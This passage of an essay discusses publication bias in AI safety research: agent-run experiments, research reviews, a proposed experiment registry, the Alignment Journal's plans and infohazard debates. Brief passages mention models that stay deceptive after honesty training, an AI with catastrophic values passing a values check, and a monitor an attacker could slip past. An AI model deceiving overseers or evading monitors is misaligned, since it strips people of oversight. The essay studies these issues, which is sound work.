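Convergence can be sensible when one approach is better. For jailbreaks and for a fault called concealing uncertainty, the agents switched to another training method once it performed better. But another experiment suggests that they were missing good options. Chen and colleagues added a judge that rejected proposals it rated as not surprising enough. For power seeking, the new winning proposal matched the original winner on the main tests and was much safer in simulated conversations. For sycophancy, the new winner scored higher on the main tests but did worse in the conversations.

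The agents' forum therefore has the same weakness as the Haverford notebooks. It contains many attempts of one kind and few of any other, so a later agent could wrongly conclude that the neglected approaches do not work. The chemists' remedy might help here too if each team reserved some runs for approaches chosen at random.

### Who can use the record

Anthropic has released the software that runs the agents, and Chen and colleagues link to their code and benchmarks. Neither announces a release of all 1,601 short papers with their scores. The study gives a few examples and describes the rest mainly with statistics. The counts in its charts for the ten faults add up to 1,660 rather than 1,601, and a full list would let readers find out why.

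The charts show 221 methods for sycophancy alone. Unless the complete record becomes public, another team using the software to work on sycophancy will start with an empty forum, and its agents may spend much of their time repeating methods that Anthropic's agents already tried.

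## Proposals for an alignment registry and journal

Human alignment researchers have no equivalent of the shared forum where Anthropic's agents recorded their attempts. A researcher whose project fails can write a post about it, as the DeepMind team did, or say nothing. Several people have proposed a more organised system, and a journal that asks for negative results opened to all authors in October 2026.

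### Failed projects on blogs and forums

During a sabbatical spent learning about AI safety, the pseudonymous BorisTheBrave (2025) tried small projects in different areas. A few produced useful results, while others "failed fast". *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* announces write-ups of several projects, covering only the failures that the author thought still had something to teach. This selection saves readers time, but they can't tell how many other projects failed.

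Posts like this are easy to miss unless somebody collects them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the third in a yearly series that tries to cover the whole field. It sorts about 800 links by topic, drawn from a year of papers, Alignment Forum posts and Twitter. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and say almost all of the work is outside their specialties.

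They also say that they track things that "didn't pan out". They list DeepMind's post on sparse autoencoders by title, among 14 outputs from the company. The title shows that the results were negative, but a reader has to open the post to learn what failed. Some entries also list critiques. The entry on unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) links to a paper arguing that the existing tests of unlearning are inconclusive.

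The review records some failures, but its main purpose is to show what people are working on now. An earlier edition was titled *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*. If everyone abandons a line of research, a list of live agendas can drop it without explaining why.

### What outsiders can infer about the laboratories

Arb Research used only public information, which leaves out much of what companies do. It estimates that more than 500 people, loosely counted, work on improving models' behaviour by adjusting their outputs, many of them on the teams that turn a newly trained model into a product. It lists 16 pieces of work on making these adjustments after a model's initial training, including some from outside the companies. The list is only a selection, but 500 people presumably try many more ideas in a year than they publish.

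Outsiders can therefore be fairly sure that the laboratories have unpublished failures, but they can't tell how many or which methods failed. A company that has published nothing about a method may never have tried it. Turner's group could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a full list, but no outside body has such a list for AI laboratories.

Changes in staffing are weak evidence about whether a method failed, too. Arb Research notes that OpenAI has named no successor to Superalignment, its former team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team's methods may not have failed, since companies also close teams because of disagreements or a change in priorities. The absence of a published failure is also hardly any evidence that a method works.

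### A registry of experiments

Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes a registry linked to a journal or similar venue. Researchers would submit their plans before running an experiment, and ideally the venue would guarantee to publish the results, whatever they are. This would combine a trial registry with Registered Reports.

Scher expected two main benefits. Researchers could see what others had already investigated and choose their projects accordingly. The records might also help automated researchers predict how AI systems will behave before release.

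The proposal has several problems, most of which Scher pointed out. A failed project provides almost no evidence about a method if the researchers were not competent, so somebody would have to check each submission. The people best able to check them may have more useful things to do.

Some safety research would also stay private, and Scher doubted that enough researchers would take part. Trial registries had the same trouble with participation until medical journals refused to publish unregistered trials. No alignment venue has that much power, because researchers can post good results online instead.

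A registry could also affect which ideas people try. Scher thought it might make their choices more alike, by drawing attention to what others were doing, or less alike, by stopping everyone from starting with the same bad idea. The convergence of Anthropic's agents only weakly supports the first possibility, because their forum may not have caused it.

Scher concluded that the registry did not seem like a very good idea, given the effort it would take and its chance of success. Writing up a failure takes work, and researchers would get little credit for it if their colleagues did not respect the venue. As easier options, Scher suggested that senior researchers publicly encourage people to publish negative results and that funders offer small grants for writing them up.

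Grants look like the better option because they pay for the time people are unwilling to give up. A funder can also look at a finished experiment before deciding whether it deserves a write-up, which partly addresses the worry about competence. But grants would not produce a full list of experiments, so a failure would stay hidden unless the researcher applied.

### A journal that pays its reviewers

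Early in 2026, a group led by Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced a peer-reviewed journal for alignment research. Its seven advisers include Scott Aaronson, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Victoria Krakovna. Charitable funds are paying for its first year.

The Alignment Journal published its plans in April. It expected to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 per paper. One possible scale started at $100 plus $20 a page, doubled that for an excellent review, and added $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. A reviewer could earn another $300 by writing a public summary of the paper. Someone who wrote an excellent review of a 20-page paper in two weeks, along with the summary, would get $1,500. The organisers thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable, because a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to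 produce.

Paying reviewers addresses Scher's worry about their time, but some government researchers, including most of those at the UK's AI Security Institute, may not accept payment. The journal planned to let them give the money to charity instead.

Under the April plans, reviewers remain anonymous while they discuss a paper, and the journal publishes their names by default if it accepts the paper. One of them writes a "reviewer abstract", which explains the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. The organisers had already tried reviewer abstracts for a conference. One conference paper's own abstract said that general abilities emerge abruptly once a model is large enough. The reviewer's abstract added that this was a purely theoretical result, in which nothing was "learned" and the amount of available data played no part.

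A summary like this could have helped readers of *Perceptrons*, because it puts the limits of a result where people will see them. But the journal writes summaries only for papers it accepts. If the authors and the reviewer can't agree on the wording, the authors may withdraw the paper, and then neither the paper nor the summary appears.

### Which failures the journal will publish

When the Alignment Journal set out its scope in September, it said that negative results "are in scope and we would like more of them". It will consider impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results and, unusually for a journal, failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the authors can explain why they failed.

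Most experimental failures will still have to be published elsewhere, because a paper in the journal has to make a claim that would matter even without the particular model, dataset or benchmark in the study. The editors expect to reject, without review, interpretability papers that report findings about a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They will also usually reject papers on training methods that lack a guiding principle and judge success mainly by performance. DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders would probably not qualify, but a paper on the obfuscated arguments problem in debate probably would.

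When the journal was first announced, a reader asked whether it would accept experiments based on their design, before the results were known. One organiser personally thought this should be a low priority, because it would take work and the journal would focus on theory. The organiser expected theory to suffer less from publication bias than experimental psychology, and compared the idea to preregistering a paper in numerical mathematics. The editorial board would make the final decision.

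This is a good reason for papers whose main result is a proof, because reviewers can check a proof without knowing what its author hoped to find. It is weaker for experiments, including the rigorous studies of misalignment in leading AI systems that the September scope includes. Researchers could easily publish the tests in which a model misbehaved and leave out the rest. The September criteria still apply to finished papers.

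The organisers also did not initially plan to publish replications of experiments. They wanted a narrow, theoretical scope so that potential authors would understand what the journal was for. One of them thought that replication mattered less in machine learning than in the physical sciences, but was open to changing the policy if the board agreed. The September scope includes refutations, so a replication that overturns a general claim might now qualify, but one that confirms an earlier result probably would not.

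MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could submit a paper. The journal's website then listed four papers under review, none of which yet had all its reviewers. One of them, *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, focuses on the limitations of 23 methods for controlling a superintelligent AI, from shutdown buttons to debate. Another works out when an AI system with catastrophic values could pass a check on its values and be released. The journal does not appear to have published a paper by early December, so it is too soon to know whether paying reviewers makes them faster or more careful.

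### Databases of questions and interventions

Another proposal from 2026 would cover the field more broadly, without reviewing papers. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen elsewhere* calls for a live database of research questions, with the latest progress on each. A second database would list proposed interventions, how many people are working on each one, and roughly how much time they spend. AI systems could collect and sort most of the information. The aim is to help people find neglected work.

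These numbers could be misleading without a record of failures. An intervention with nobody working on it may be a neglected opportunity, or people may have tried it and found that it did not work. A newcomer who chooses it could repeat a failed approach. Adding past attempts and their results would help, but software can only collect what somebody has written down. The website AISafety.com keeps a "graveyard" of discontinued projects, though a project can also close because it ran out of money.

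The proposal warns that the databases could help people working against the AI safety community. Restricting access might reduce this risk, but according to the proposal, it would be difficult and could defeat the purpose.

### The case for keeping research secret

Others worry more broadly that published research could be an infohazard, which is true information that could cause harm if it spread. One alignment researcher has argued that nearly all AI research could be an infohazard, including research meant to make AI safe.

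In this argument, alignment researchers are in a race against people trying to make AI systems more powerful, who are far more numerous and have far more money. If those people build a superintelligent system first, alignment researchers' progress may not matter. Researchers should therefore ask before publishing whether their work will help alignment more than it helps make AI more powerful. An insight into how models work, or how to make them follow instructions, is useful to anyone building one. On this view, even a small contribution to making AI more powerful is harmful, and so is drawing more attention to an idea that is already public. The researcher recommends sharing such work only privately with trusted colleagues.

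This side's best example is training on human ratings. Safety researchers helped develop it, and companies used it to turn systems that predicted text into popular chatbots. People still disagree about how much it sped up AI development.

Several researchers replied that useful ideas of this kind are rare. Companies already have more ideas than they can test, and usually ignore an outsider's suggestion unless it comes with strong experimental evidence. Another reply made a rough calculation, assuming that the people making AI more powerful outnumber equally able safety researchers by more than ten to one. Even if every safety researcher joined them, AI development would speed up by less than 10%. If secrecy halved the pace of safety research, it would do much more damage. This reply is convincing for ordinary papers, but an average is a poor guide to the effect of a rare, very important discovery.

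As a compromise, research groups could share results internally first, then consider the risks before releasing them more widely. Internal sharing would exclude many newcomers and independent researchers, who are also the least likely to hear about failures in conversation.

### Is a failed method safer to publish?

A failed safety method is usually less risky to publish than a successful one, because it gives nobody a working tool. Withholding a failure can also do more harm than withholding a success, because others may rely on a safeguard that doesn't work rather than just go without a useful method.

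Some reports should not be published immediately. Suppose a company uses an AI monitor to catch dangerous commands, and researchers find that it misses commands written in a certain way. An attacker could use their report to get past the monitor. The researchers could warn the company first and publish the details once it has replaced the monitor.

A method can also fail at its safety purpose and still make a model more powerful. For example, training meant to make a model honest might leave it just as deceptive but better at long tasks. The researchers could report the failure and withhold the training details, but then nobody else could check whether the method failed because of bad settings. Even a report of a complete failure can save another company the money it would have spent trying the method, though that matters little if the method had no commercial use.

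Scher noticed two further problems with a registry. First, if it left out dangerous research, the gaps might show a novice where to look. Scher was not persuaded by this, because the same argument would apply to any clear overview of the field. Second, a public plan puts pressure on researchers to publish the result even if it turns out to be dangerous, and if they refuse, their refusal is itself a clue. The registry could keep sensitive plans private for a time, as some researchers already do with Registered Reports. It would then need to publish at least the number of private plans, or outsiders could not tell that any results were missing.
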